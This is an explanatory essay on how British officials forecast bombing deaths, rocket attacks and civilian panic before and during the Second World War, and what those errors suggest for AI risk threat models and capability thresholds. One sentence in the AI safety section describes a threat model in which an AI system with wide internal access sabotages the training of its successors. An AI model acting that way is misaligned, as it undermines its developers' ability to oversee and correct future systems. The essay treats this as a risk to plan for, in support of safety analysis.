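# Forecasts of new weapons before their use, and what their errors teach about AI threat models

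## How a forecast about a new weapon is made and judged

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated Britain's preparations for war, assumed that a German bombing campaign would last sixty days and might kill 600,000 people. The Blitz, the bombing of British cities from September 1940 to May 1941, killed about 41,000 in eight months. Governments and AI companies are now preparing for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms that AI systems might make easier, and like the planners of 1937 they have little experience to go on. They may overestimate the harm, as the committee did, or underestimate it, as many experts underestimated the effects of the submarine and the atomic bomb.

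A figure like 600,000 deaths rests on two kinds of prediction. A capability forecast predicts what a weapon will be able to do, and an effect forecast predicts the harm that will follow from its use. In 1937 the Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force, predicted that by April 1939 Germany would have 1,710 bombers able to drop 2,250 tons of bombs a day. Even if that capability forecast had been exactly right, the predicted death toll could have been wrong by a factor of ten, because deaths also depended on where the Germans sent the bombers, how many got through and how much harm each ton of bombs did. *The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services, explains that the Air Staff allowed for some of this by assuming that a third of the bombers would go to France. The Air Staff then subtracted more for fighters, ground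 defences, bad weather, forced landings and British counter-attacks, and arrived at 644 tons a day, less than a third of the tonnage it thought the bombers could drop.

The purpose of a number also matters. Planners choose a planning figure so that their preparations will suffice in a bad case, and it need not be their best guess. A hospital that plans for the average winter, for example, will run short of beds about every second year. The 1937 estimate was a planning figure. The committee wanted to know what it might cost to compensate civilians for death and injury, and Titmuss, in *The Expected Consequences*, held that the government had a duty to consider the worst that might happen. The Air Staff allowed for as much as 3,500 tons of bombs on the opening day of a war, which was more than it estimated the whole German bomber force could drop in a day.

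It is unfair to call a worst-case estimate a failed prediction merely because the worst did not happen. But Titmuss found that officials sometimes mistook possibilities for facts, however carefully the experts had qualified them, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute the Air Staff's estimates. Churchill later recalled that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. A figure meant for sizing a compensation scheme was a poor guide to whether to confront him, because that decision needed a best guess as well as a worst case.

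### Expected harm as a product

A threat model is a stated chain of steps from a capability to a harm, naming who acts, by what means and against what defences. Most threat models, once somebody puts numbers in them, come down to one multiplication:

expected harm = probability of use × scale of use × harm per unit × share that defences fail to prevent

The probability of use is the chance that anyone uses the weapon in the feared way within a stated period. Scale is how much of it they use, counted in units such as tons of bombs, missiles or attempted break-ins. Harm per unit is the harm one ton, missile or attempt does if nothing stops it, and a forecaster who holds it fixed is using a multiplier. The last factor depends on countermeasures, which are anything the attacked side does to reduce the weapon's effect, such as flying fighter aircraft or building shelters.

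Titmuss listed the four estimates British officials needed: casualties per ton of bombs, the strength of the enemy's air force, the strength of British defences and the rate of enemy output. The air force's strength and the rate of output together give the scale of use. None of the four covers the probability of use. The planners assumed that a massed attack on London would come and estimated the harm it would do.

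Suppose that a country fears a neighbour will fire a new missile at its cities within ten years, and that its forecasters set every factor twice too high. With invented numbers:

| Factor | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of use | 25% | 50% |
| Missiles fired | 400 | 800 |
| Deaths per missile that gets through | 10 | 20 |
| Share that defences fail to stop | 30% | 60% |
| **Expected deaths** | **300** | **4,800** |

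No entry in the forecast looks wild on its own, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might accept them all, but their product is sixteen times too high. Random errors would have partly cancelled. For the product to be this far off, the errors must all have raised it, which tends to happen when the same influence affects every factor. Fear can have this effect, and Titmuss thought that the fears of ordinary people, statesmen and service chiefs all magnified the threat. Prudence can have it too, because if four offices each add a sensible margin to their own factor, the margins multiply into one larger than any of them chose.

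Errors in opposite directions are harder to catch because they can cancel out. If the forecast keeps the 800 missiles but lowers the deaths per missile to five, and the other two factors are correct, it predicts 300 deaths, which is exactly right. An intelligence officer who then corrects the missile count to 400 will make the forecast worse, because it falls to 150.

The British forecast of damage to houses also contained two errors that offset each other. Before the war, officials expected a year of heavy bombing to destroy at least 500,000 houses and substantially damage another one to two million. By the end of May 1944, according to Titmuss in *Arithmetic of Stress*, the government had counted about 175,000 houses destroyed and some three million damaged, though perhaps a quarter of the damage count came from houses hit more than once. The categories do not match exactly, and the forecast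 of destroyed houses was plainly too high, but the rough total of houses affected looks reasonable. However, the Germans had dropped much less than the planners expected, and each ton of explosive did more damage to houses than the planners had allowed for. The overestimate of tonnage hid the underestimate of damage per ton. As a result, homelessness took the authorities by surprise when thirty-five civilians lost the use of their homes for every one the bombs killed.

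### Judging a forecast afterwards

Many forecasts about weapons are conditional, meaning they estimate the harm that would follow if somebody used the weapon in a certain way. In the missile example, the true expected harm is 300 deaths, but nobody will ever observe that number, because about 1,200 people die if the neighbour attacks and none die if it does not. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast, and no evidence about how many people each missile would have killed.

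In 1938 the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department, which planned civil defence, assumed that gas would make up a quarter of the German bomb load, though it noted that the use of gas "remains problematical". Germany dropped no gas on Britain, so the war did not test what officials believed gas would do to a city.

The bombing estimate was conditional too. It assumed that the war would open with a knock-out blow, an attempt to bomb the country into surrender within days or weeks, but the mass attack on London came a year later. Airminded's blog post *The expected holocaust* puts the forecast at about ten times the civilian casualties of the whole war. In the discussion below the post, the historian Brett Holman doubted that a sudden attack in September 1939 would have knocked Britain out, but thought it could have been a lot uglier than the Blitz. He also pointed out that Germany did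 not have the forces for it. The later timing therefore only partly excuses the forecasters, because they had misjudged Germany's capability as well.

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that prompts precautions which then keep it from coming true. Britain used its extra year to prepare for bombing, and some people survived because planners had expected heavy casualties. Any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can offer this explanation, so it needs checking, ideally by comparing cases where the precautions varied. Titmuss did this for evacuation. Casualty rates in London fell steeply even a few miles from the centre, so moving people a short distance must have saved lives. But a ton of bombs caused well under half the casualties that officials had expected, and he did not think precautions could explain the whole difference. He attributed part of it to precautions and the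 late start of the attack, and the rest to uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on high explosive, and exaggerated ideas about bombing and German air power.

People remember failed forecasts more than correct ones. The same British planners expected raids on the ports and the provincial centres of industry, and Plymouth, Hull and Coventry were bombed. They thought a bacteriological attack unlikely, and none came. Hardly anyone quotes these forecasts, because correct predictions make dull stories. A collection of famous failures can show how forecasts go wrong but not how often. To measure that, researchers fix their list of forecasts before the outcomes are known.

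### Threat models and thresholds in AI safety

The term "threat model" means much the same in AI safety as it does for weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the developer of the Claude models manages catastrophic risks, describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". One difference is that a person or a government is always behind a bomber, while in some of Anthropic's threat models the AI system itself is the one acting. For instance, a system with wide access inside an AI company might sabotage the training of its successors. In these cases, the probability of use depends on how the system is inclined to behave.

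The same multiplication applies almost unchanged to misuse by people. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does, and combined these into an expected yearly loss. The numbers of attackers and attempts correspond to the probability and scale of use, and the chance of success reflects the defenders' work. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to choose the scenarios, each of which has an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). Its example lists give 560 combinations, which the researchers narrow down based on what attackers have done before and what is plausible.

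Murray and colleagues made each estimate first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers who have it, to find the uplift, meaning the improvement AI brings over earlier tools. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while an estimate of the number of attackers can be off by any factor. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

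AI companies mostly decide by a simpler rule. They set capability thresholds, which are points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR counted twelve developers with published policies of this general kind. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Its planned safeguards at that level include automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and security against theft.

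The thresholds come from threat models. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

Capability thresholds are attractive because a company can test for them before release, using benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and expert trials, whereas it cannot test how many criminals will try to misuse the model. But capability is only one of the factors that determine risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, acknowledges that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk. Murray and colleagues go further,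 arguing that if nobody measures the risk itself, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguard is enough. Some companies do consider other factors at a later stage. Before releasing a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, Google considers how well its safeguards work, what other public models can already do and how often related harms have occurred.

Crossing a threshold also does not always bind a company in the same way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow those recommendations if its rivals do not.

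Companies also use thresholds much as the Air Staff used planning figures, acting on the bad case before they know whether it is real. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches its "High" level to have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" to have them during development as well. In August 2026 the company said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra, and it paused some work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

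The bad case turned out to be true. On September 1 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That settled the capability forecast, but the effect forecast still depended on who would use the model against whom and how much the safeguards would stop. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful use.

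## Deaths from bombing in Britain

OpenAI could test Astra's capabilities before releasing it, but the British Air Staff had only the records of German raids in the First World War when it tried to estimate in 1924 how many people a bombing campaign would kill. Titmuss traced how the Air Staff used those records, and his footnotes give enough detail to redo the calculation.

### Fifty casualties per ton

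The Air Staff started from sixteen night raids that German aeroplanes made on London in 1917 and 1918. According to *The Expected Consequences*, the raids killed 270 people and injured 818, a total of 1,088 casualties. The Air Staff believed that the Germans had dropped 21 tons of bombs, which gave 52 casualties per ton. It rounded this figure to 50.

Both numbers in that division were doubtful. The official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5, which lowers the rate to 44 casualties per ton. The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 killed or hurt in a rush for a shelter in the East End. Without them, 930 casualties remain, or 38 per ton. There is no reason to think that such accidents rise in proportion to the tonnage, although future raids would cause them too, which is an argument for counting them.

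A few bombs also had a large effect on the result. One that hit the Odhams printing works in Long Acre killed 38 people and injured 85, more than a tenth of all the casualties. People were using the basement as a temporary shelter (Jones, 2015, *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*). Without those casualties, the corrected rate would have been 33.

The Air Staff then assumed that a third of the casualties would die, although only a quarter had died in the sixteen raids. It therefore expected nearly 17 deaths per ton. Its own records supported about ten deaths per ton, using the higher tonnage and excluding the shells and the shelter rush.

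The choice of raids mattered more than any of these mistakes. Two daylight raids on London had caused 121 casualties per ton of bombs, while all the bombs dropped on Britain during the First World War, about 300 tons, had caused only 16 per ton. The simplest extrapolation would have used the rate for the whole war, which turned out to be roughly right for British cities, although Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*, a talk by Holman, describes the pre-war forecasts as little more than naive extrapolation from that war. The Air Staff reasonably preferred the London raids because London was more crowded than the places where many of the other bombs fell. But a planner who compared 16, 52 and 121 should have treated the rate as very uncertain. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of fifty came from, but they kept using it.

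### From a multiplier to a million burial forms

The assumed rate stayed at fifty casualties per ton of bombs while the expected tonnage rose. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who was presiding over the Committee of Imperial Defence, wrote that an enemy could drop 75 tons a day on London, according to *The Expected Attack*. By 1937 the Air Staff's figure was 644 tons a day. The committee's forecast was 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. At fifty casualties per ton, those 1.8 million casualties would require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day for sixty days.

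A fixed rate of casualties per ton does not make sense on this scale. Planners expected London to be the main target, and 1.8 million casualties would have been a fifth of its nine million people. Many of the survivors would have left long before the sixtieth day, so each further ton would have hit fewer people. This was Titmuss's first objection to the multiplier.

Government departments used the casualty forecasts to estimate what they would need. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass graves and burning bodies in lime instead. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

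Lloyd's and the insurance companies decided in October 1936 to refuse war risks, and in April 1937 the Cabinet decided that the state could not insure against air raids either. A committee then considered whether the government could pay some compensation, and it needed a second multiplier, for damage to property. Each ton of bombs had done about £14,250 of damage over the whole of the First World War, but £35,000 over the twelve months to May 1918, and the committee used the higher figure. It concluded that three weeks of bombing might do £550 million of damage, about 5% of the value of all property in Britain. The lower figure would have given about £220 million. In October 1938 the Cabinet accepted that it could promise no more than partial compensation after the war.

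Preparing for too many casualties also harmed patients. When war broke out, hospitals sent them home untreated to free beds for the wounded, according to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950).

### Barcelona

In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs. The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department therefore raised its estimate from 50 to 72 casualties per ton. A third of the Barcelona casualties had died, and the department arbitrarily divided the rest equally between serious and slight injuries. It thus expected each ton to kill 24 people, seriously injure 24 and slightly injure 24. It used this formula to decide how many first-aid posts and rescue parties the country needed.

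About six months after it began using these figures, the Home Office received data for nearly the whole war in Barcelona. Bombers had dropped 730 tons on the city, and each ton had caused an average of 17.2 casualties (3.5 killed and 13.7 injured). The March raids accounted for under 6% of the tonnage but about a quarter of the casualties. Without them, the average was 14 per ton. The department had planned for every ton to cause as many casualties as a ton had in the worst raids.

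Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the new data reached all the divisions that needed it, or how they interpreted it. Until November 1938 the Home Office had no regular arrangement for passing Spanish reports to the Ministry of Health. The ministry's officials planning relief for the homeless and the Air Raid Precautions Department had worked from different reports. Anyone who compared Barcelona's 17.2 with the 16 from the First World War would have seen that the two estimates were close, and that both were about a third of the official rate.

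### The Blitz against the forecast

Two appendices to Titmuss's history, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, give the totals needed to check the 1937 estimate:

| | 1937 estimate | London, 1940–41 | United Kingdom, 1940–41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 60 days | two years | two years |
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 8,200 | 57,000 |
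| Deaths | 600,000 | 20,100 | 44,700 |
| Deaths per ton | 17 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The Germans did eventually drop more than 36,000 tons of bombs on Britain, but far more slowly than the committee had expected, and they killed about a thirteenth of the number it had expected. The committee's estimate implied 10,000 deaths a day, whereas bombing killed 6,968 people in all of September 1940, the deadliest month of the Blitz, according to *The Dangers of the Blitz Spirit* (Overy, 2013).

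If the planners pictured all 36,000 tons falling on London, they overestimated the tonnage there by a factor of four and the deaths per ton by a factor of seven. The second factor slightly overstates their error, because the tonnage in the table includes incendiary bombs. In *Arithmetic of Stress* Titmuss estimated that a ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen. The fair comparison is therefore between the planners' 50 casualties per ton, 17 of them deaths, and Titmuss's 15 to 20, four or five of them deaths. He concluded that the forecasts were so high more because of the casualty rate than the tonnage, and the table supports this.

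The tonnage is uncertain. Britain had no nationwide count of fallen bombs until September 1941. For the Blitz, officials estimated how many bombers had come and assumed an average load for each. German claims for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times the British figures. If the British figures were too low by that factor throughout the war, the Air Staff's view of German strength was more accurate than it looks, but its multiplier was even further off. Hansard (1946) records the Home Secretary telling Parliament that 12,745 tons had fallen on London, including flying bombs and rockets, and Titmuss gives 12,222. The small difference suggests that the totals were added correctly, but both figures came from the British government and could share the same mistakes.

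### Why each ton killed fewer people

Evacuation cannot explain most of the gap between the forecast of 50 casualties per ton of bombs and the actual rate, because the rate was far below 50 even in districts that remained crowded. From January to May 1941, a ton of bombs on the London region caused about 20 casualties where more than forty people lived on each acre, and 2.9 where fewer than five did.

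Shelters may have reduced casualties more. Overy cites a survey in which 51% of the families who stayed in the cities either could not or did not take shelter. If shelters protected everyone else perfectly, the casualty rate without them would have roughly doubled, to between 30 and 40 per ton, which is about the corrected rate for the First World War. That is a generous upper limit, because some trench shelters were waterlogged or liable to cave in, and some brick ones collapsed on the people inside. Londoners had also taken shelter in 1917 and 1918. Jones cites an estimate that as many as 300,000 used the Underground and another 500,000 may have used basements and cellars. The Air Staff's rate of fifty therefore already reflected a good deal of sheltering.

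Overy thinks the death toll was remarkably high. In 1940 and 1941 it took 1.3 tonnes of bombs to kill one person in Britain and ten tonnes to kill one in Germany. He attributes this to poor shelters in crowded districts and to the many people who refused to use any shelter. His view is compatible with Titmuss's account, because bombing killed far fewer people than officials had feared, even though better precautions would have saved many of those who died.

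Bad aim explains part of the difference between the national figures and those for cities. Before the war the Air Ministry imagined a squadron of 27 bombers dropping forty tons at once into a square a quarter of a mile on each side. In practice, British bombs aimed at Germany often fell in open country. The Germans had easier targets in the docks, which they could find from the shape of the coast and which had crowded housing around them. Scattered bombing helps explain why Britain as a whole suffered less than one death per ton, but it matters less for Titmuss's 15 to 20 casualties, because he was counting bombs that hit cities.

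The Germans also bombed mostly at night, and bombs dropped by day caused about 50% more casualties per ton. The British had expected daylight attacks but had based their casualty multiplier on night raids, so the switch to night bombing explains little of their forecast's error.

Radar and fighter aircraft mainly reduced how much the Germans could drop. According to Airminded, radar lengthened the warning before bombers reached London from about ten minutes to thirty or forty, and fighters weakened the daylight offensive. The longer warning gave people more time to reach a shelter, but neither radar nor fighters made a bomb less dangerous to the people it caught.

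The remaining factor is the late start. In the discussion below its post on expected casualties, Airminded adds that attacks did most damage in cities the Germans had not bombed before, because emergency services learned quickly from their first raids. A massive attack in September 1939 would have denied them that practice and might well have caused more casualties per ton, but there is little evidence that it would have caused three times as many. The Germans sent 330 bombers against Coventry on one night in November 1940, yet the city's casualty rate for the Blitz was similar to Birmingham's rate of about 16 per ton.

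So part of the error must lie in the figure of fifty itself. Before 1936 the government had been unwilling to pay for research on explosive bombs, though it had studied defence against gas for years. Two scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, got much closer by using new data on the effects of bombs. In June 1940 they predicted the results of a raid by 500 bombers on a typical town, and happened to choose Coventry. A government book later claimed that the November raid had confirmed their forecast of damage and casualties exactly. Titmuss pointed out that the real raid involved 330 bombers and half as many bombs as they had assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb must have done about twice the harm that Bernal and Garwood had predicted, and the overestimate of the attack hid this underestimate.

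Titmuss was reluctant to blame officials for preparing for the worst, since they could not have known when the attack would come or how heavy it would be. People outside government were no calmer. In June 1939 the Air Raid Defence League, a campaigning body, published a pamphlet suggesting that 3,000 tons of bombs on crowded districts could cause at least 200,000 casualties, or about 67 per ton.

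This is a good defence of the tonnage forecast, since nobody in London could know what Germany would decide to do. It is a weaker defence of the multiplier, because officials could have corrected the arithmetic from published figures, paid for experiments with explosives, and circulated the later data from Barcelona.

### Flying bombs and rockets

By 1943 the British had plenty of experience of having their cities bombed. That spring, the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, received reports of a German long-range rocket. The government asked Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate. In May he reported that the rocket might carry a warhead of up to ten tons.

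*The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's air defence, describes how the Ministry of Home Security used this to estimate deaths. In February 1941 a two-and-a-half-ton bomb had killed eighty people in a London suburb. The ministry calculated from this that a ten-ton warhead might kill 600. If one rocket fell on the London area every hour for thirty days, 108,000 people might die.

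The ministry had repeated the Barcelona mistake by starting from an exceptionally deadly bomb. At Titmuss's average of four or five deaths per ton, a bomb of that size would have killed about eleven people. Scaling up the actual death toll in strict proportion to the weight of explosive gives 320 deaths, but the area a blast wrecks normally grows more slowly than that weight. The monthly total was less extreme. It works out at 150 deaths per rocket, or 15 per ton of warhead, which is still close to the 17 that the Air Staff had assumed in 1924. The forecasters had learned to expect overlapping craters and evacuation to bring the total down considerably, but they still thought a month of rockets would cause at least five times the casualties of September 1940.

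The rocket, later known as the V-2, killed 2,754 people, according to *England's Ordeal*, a newspaper report of April 1945. Titmuss counted 518 that fell in the London region over seven months. Even if every death happened there, each rocket killed about five people. The estimate of 108,000 was 39 times too high, and the error divides up neatly:

| | 1943 estimate | Result | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
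| Rockets on London | 720 | 518 | 1.4 times |
| Tons per warhead | 10 | 1 | 10 times |
| Deaths per ton | 15 | 5.3 | 2.8 times |

The biggest mistake was about the rocket's capability. British experts mostly assumed that it burned cordite, a solid propellant, when it burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Without knowing the fuel, they could not work out the rocket's weight from photographs. In August 1944, after studying captured documents and the remains of a rocket that had come down in Sweden, the physicist R. V. Jones estimated that the warhead weighed about one ton.

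The error in the casualty rate was more avoidable. Britain already had the data for a good rate in 1943, but the ministry based its rate on one unusually deadly night instead of the Blitz average. For 518 rockets with one-ton warheads, that average gives 2,100 to 2,600 deaths, close to the actual number.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that the Germans would put so much effort into such an unwieldy rocket, and suspected a hoax to hide some other weapon, perhaps a flying bomb. He was wrong to dismiss the rocket, but the Germans were developing a flying bomb, and the huge rocket he found implausible did not exist. Air Scientific Intelligence (1943) thought that production was probably small and that the rate of bombardment would not be high, which was a useful objection to the scenario of one rocket an hour.

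Sandys cared more about getting countermeasures started than about the exact size of the weapon, and the alarming figure got them started. The government planned to move 100,000 Londoners to safer areas, and in August 1943 it sent 597 bombers to attack the research station at Peenemünde and lost forty of them.

The flying bomb, or V-1, arrived first, in June 1944. Just before the attack, senior British officers thought that the launch sites might deliver 400 tons of explosive in their first ten hours. Churchill (1944), in *The Robot Bomb Campaign*, told Parliament on 6 July that the Germans had launched between 100 and 150 bombs a day, each weighing about a ton. By then about 2,750 bombs had killed an average of almost exactly one person each. Churchill admitted that the government's expectations had been "considerably in excess of what actually happened".

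He gave much of the credit to the bombing of the launch sites. Without it, he thought, the attack would have started perhaps six months earlier and been much heavier. *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of a history of the Royal Air Force, agrees that the bombing was the most serious cause of delay. But it reports that in September 1943 the factory was delivering two flying bombs a day, and that the Germans did not expect to reach their target of 5,000 a month before June 1944. So they could hardly have launched a much heavier attack that winter, even without the bombing.

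The defences over England reduced the harm. According to Time's *The Score for Robots*, a third of the flying bombs got through in the first week and 9% in the last. Forecasters who assumed that the same share would keep getting through would have been wrong within three months.

Success then made the British too confident. On 6 September 1944, with Allied armies advancing through France and Belgium, the Vice-Chiefs of Staff concluded that London no longer needed to expect rocket attacks. An intelligence officer objected that rockets could still reach London from the western Netherlands, according to *The Long-Range Rocket*, another chapter of the air defence history. The first rocket to hit London landed in Chiswick on 8 September and killed three people.

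Once rockets were landing, officials could count them and study the results. In November, the Ministry of Home Security's *A comparison of the expected number of casualties per bomb* (1944) used a survey of shelters in Wandsworth to conclude that a rocket caused one and a half to two times as many casualties as a flying bomb. In December, intelligence staff thought it unlikely that the Germans would aim more than 125 rockets a week at London in February 1945. If 40% arrived, London would receive about eight a day, according to the Chiefs of Staff's *Minutes of C.O.S. (44) 397th Meeting* (1944). In the worst week of that February, 71 rockets hit southern England. About half of all the rockets that hit land fell in the London region, so London probably received about five a day that week. The forecast was again too high, but this time by less than a factor of two.

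## Panic and surrender under bombing

The British officials who expected bombing to kill hundreds of thousands of people also worried that the survivors would panic. According to the theory of the knock-out blow, enough of them would panic to force a surrender while the army and navy were still intact. The theory's best-known advocate was Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer who had commanded one of the first military aviation units.

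### The theory of the knock-out blow

Douhet's *The Command of the Air* (1921) begins with the difficulty of defending against air attack. An attacker can send all its aircraft against any one of twenty cities. A defender who does not know which city is next needs an equal force at each, and so needs twenty times as many aircraft as the attacker. Douhet thought such a defence absurd and concluded that a country could protect itself only by destroying the enemy's air force first, preferably on the ground.

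He then calculated how many bombers it would take to destroy a city centre. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or poison gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle 500 metres across has a hundred times that area, so destroying it would take ten tons of these materials, or twenty tons of bombs including the metal casings. Ten aircraft could carry that much. If half of an air force's 1,000 bombers flew each day, they could therefore destroy fifty such areas.

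This works only if the bombs fall in an even pattern. If they fell at random within the circle, many would hit ground that other bombs had already wrecked, and about 37% of the area would be undamaged. If some bombs missed the circle, even more of it would survive. Douhet knew that bombing was less accurate than artillery, but he thought accuracy unnecessary against targets as large as cities.

In the last step of his argument, Douhet thought that an infantry regiment might keep fighting after losing two-thirds of its men, but that factory workers would scatter once they saw a single machine shop destroyed. In a passage reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that the people would eventually "rise up and demand an end to the war". He expected this to take very few days (Dudney 2011, *Douhet*). He had little evidence. His main example was Treviso, an Italian town that survived 32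 raids between 1916 and 1918 after most of its people left. He argued that the same bombs, dropped in one day, would have destroyed the town and killed nearly everyone in it.

Hugh Trenchard, who commanded Britain's long-range bombers in 1918 and led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, had similar views. He claimed the moral effect of bombing was twenty times its material effect, and The Spectator (1919) wrote that most Londoners would agree. This ratio seems hard to measure, but RAF intelligence officers did inspect the targets after the armistice, and their findings filled seven volumes. In *Biplanes and Bombsights*, Williams (1999) compared those findings with the Air Ministry's official assessment of January 1920 and found that the ministry had greatly exaggerated the results. Trenchard's own headquarters had written all the wartime reports, and after the war the RAF needed to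 justify its existence as a separate service.

Many theorists also misunderstood how the First World War had ended. As Biddle (2025) explains in *Reflecting on the Great War and the Birth of Airpower*, they believed that the German army and navy had never lost, and that a war-weary population at home had given up. If that were true, attacking the population directly would make sense.

In Britain the theory became famous through a speech to Parliament in November 1932 by Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who was then a senior minister. "The bomber will always get through," he said. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1932) records his argument. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud and fog. No country could put up enough aircraft to do that. Baldwin concluded that the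 only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

Baldwin, speaking in a debate on disarmament, was appalled by this prospect, but advocates of bombing often borrowed his words, according to the introduction to a reprint of the speech, *The Air Threat*. Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019) describes a later debate in which nobody disputed the phrase. Baldwin used it to argue that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour used it to argue that air armaments were futile.

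Baldwin's geometric argument was reasonable in 1932, when defenders had no good way to find bombers in cloud. Radar gave them one within a few years. It also undermined Douhet's argument about the twenty cities, because controllers could now send the same fighters to whichever city the bombers approached.

Many bombers still got through, so Baldwin was right that nobody could promise to protect the man in the street. But defenders could inflict enough losses to make a bombing campaign hard to sustain, even without stopping every raid. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2024) reports that for most of 1941 and 1942 the RAF dropped barely fifty tons of bombs for every aircraft it lost. Such losses matter far more in a campaign that lasts for years than in one that makes the enemy surrender within a week.

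### Forecasts of panic

In 1924 the British government's first committee on air raid precautions concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. It thought chaos would most likely come from a collapse of morale among the people who ran vital public services. According to *The Expected Consequences*, the committee had heard that more than 10,000 people had packed into one Underground station during the raids of 1917–18. It also had reports from railways and factories about how raids affected their workers.

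The crowds in the Underground were weak evidence of panic, because the government had prepared hardly any shelters and going underground is a sensible response to bombs. Titmuss made this point in 1950 and found little sign that officials had considered it. In 1931 another committee, planning the evacuation of London, saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" and suggested a police cordon around the city. From December 1937 the Commissioner of Police sought some 17,000 regular troops, in addition to 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations. When the Ministry of Health was planning relief for air raid refugees in 1939, it asked the India Office for someone experienced in managing large masses of people and got a retired police chief.

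Psychiatrists were even more pessimistic. In October 1938 eighteen specialists warned the ministry that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculated that this ratio, applied to the government's casualty estimates, meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. The psychiatrists wanted treatment centres in the bombed areas, special hospitals and camps outside them, and teams to travel between them.

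Much of that total came from the inflated casualty estimates. Even if the Blitz had caused three psychiatric cases for every person it killed or seriously injured, as predicted, there would have been only about 250,000 psychiatric cases.

The ratio had no good basis either. The psychiatrists had little experience of civilians under bombing, and often extrapolated from soldiers in the First World War, sometimes only from those who had broken down. They assumed civilians would do worse than soldiers because civilians lacked uniforms, discipline and the company of a trained group. *Argument of Strain*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history, argues that civilians had other advantages, since they could stay with their families and had more freedom to decide how to cope.

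In May 1939, before the war, the Ministry of Health obtained some better evidence from Professor Mira, a psychiatrist in Barcelona. He reported no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses during the civil war, and said that hysteria and severe anxiety were very rare. He was more concerned about the many people injured by reckless driving. One psychiatrist's account could not settle the matter, but it came from a bombed city, and some British specialists had been citing Spain as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

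### What happened in British cities

The expected wave of psychiatric patients did not come. Titmuss reported that fewer people attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses during the raids of 1940–41 than before, and that the suicide rate among women in 1941 was about 20% below its pre-war average. He left men out of the suicide comparison because so many had joined the armed forces. In a sample of over 28,000 clinic cases from 1940 to 1942, psychiatrists connected only about 3% with air raids, and at least a third of those patients had a history of psychiatric trouble.

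Most people also kept working. The Ministry of Home Security found that absence from work after a raid depended mainly on damage to houses. Workers who permanently lost their homes took about six days off on average. Harrison and Voth report electricity data suggesting that economic activity in bombed cities typically fell by 10% to 25% and recovered within ten days, though Coventry took six weeks.

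Many thousands of people left some cities every evening to sleep in the countryside, a practice called trekking, which alarmed the government in the spring of 1941. However, apart from those with badly damaged homes, trekkers missed no more work than people who slept at home. They were afraid of the bombs, and leaving let them get a night's rest.

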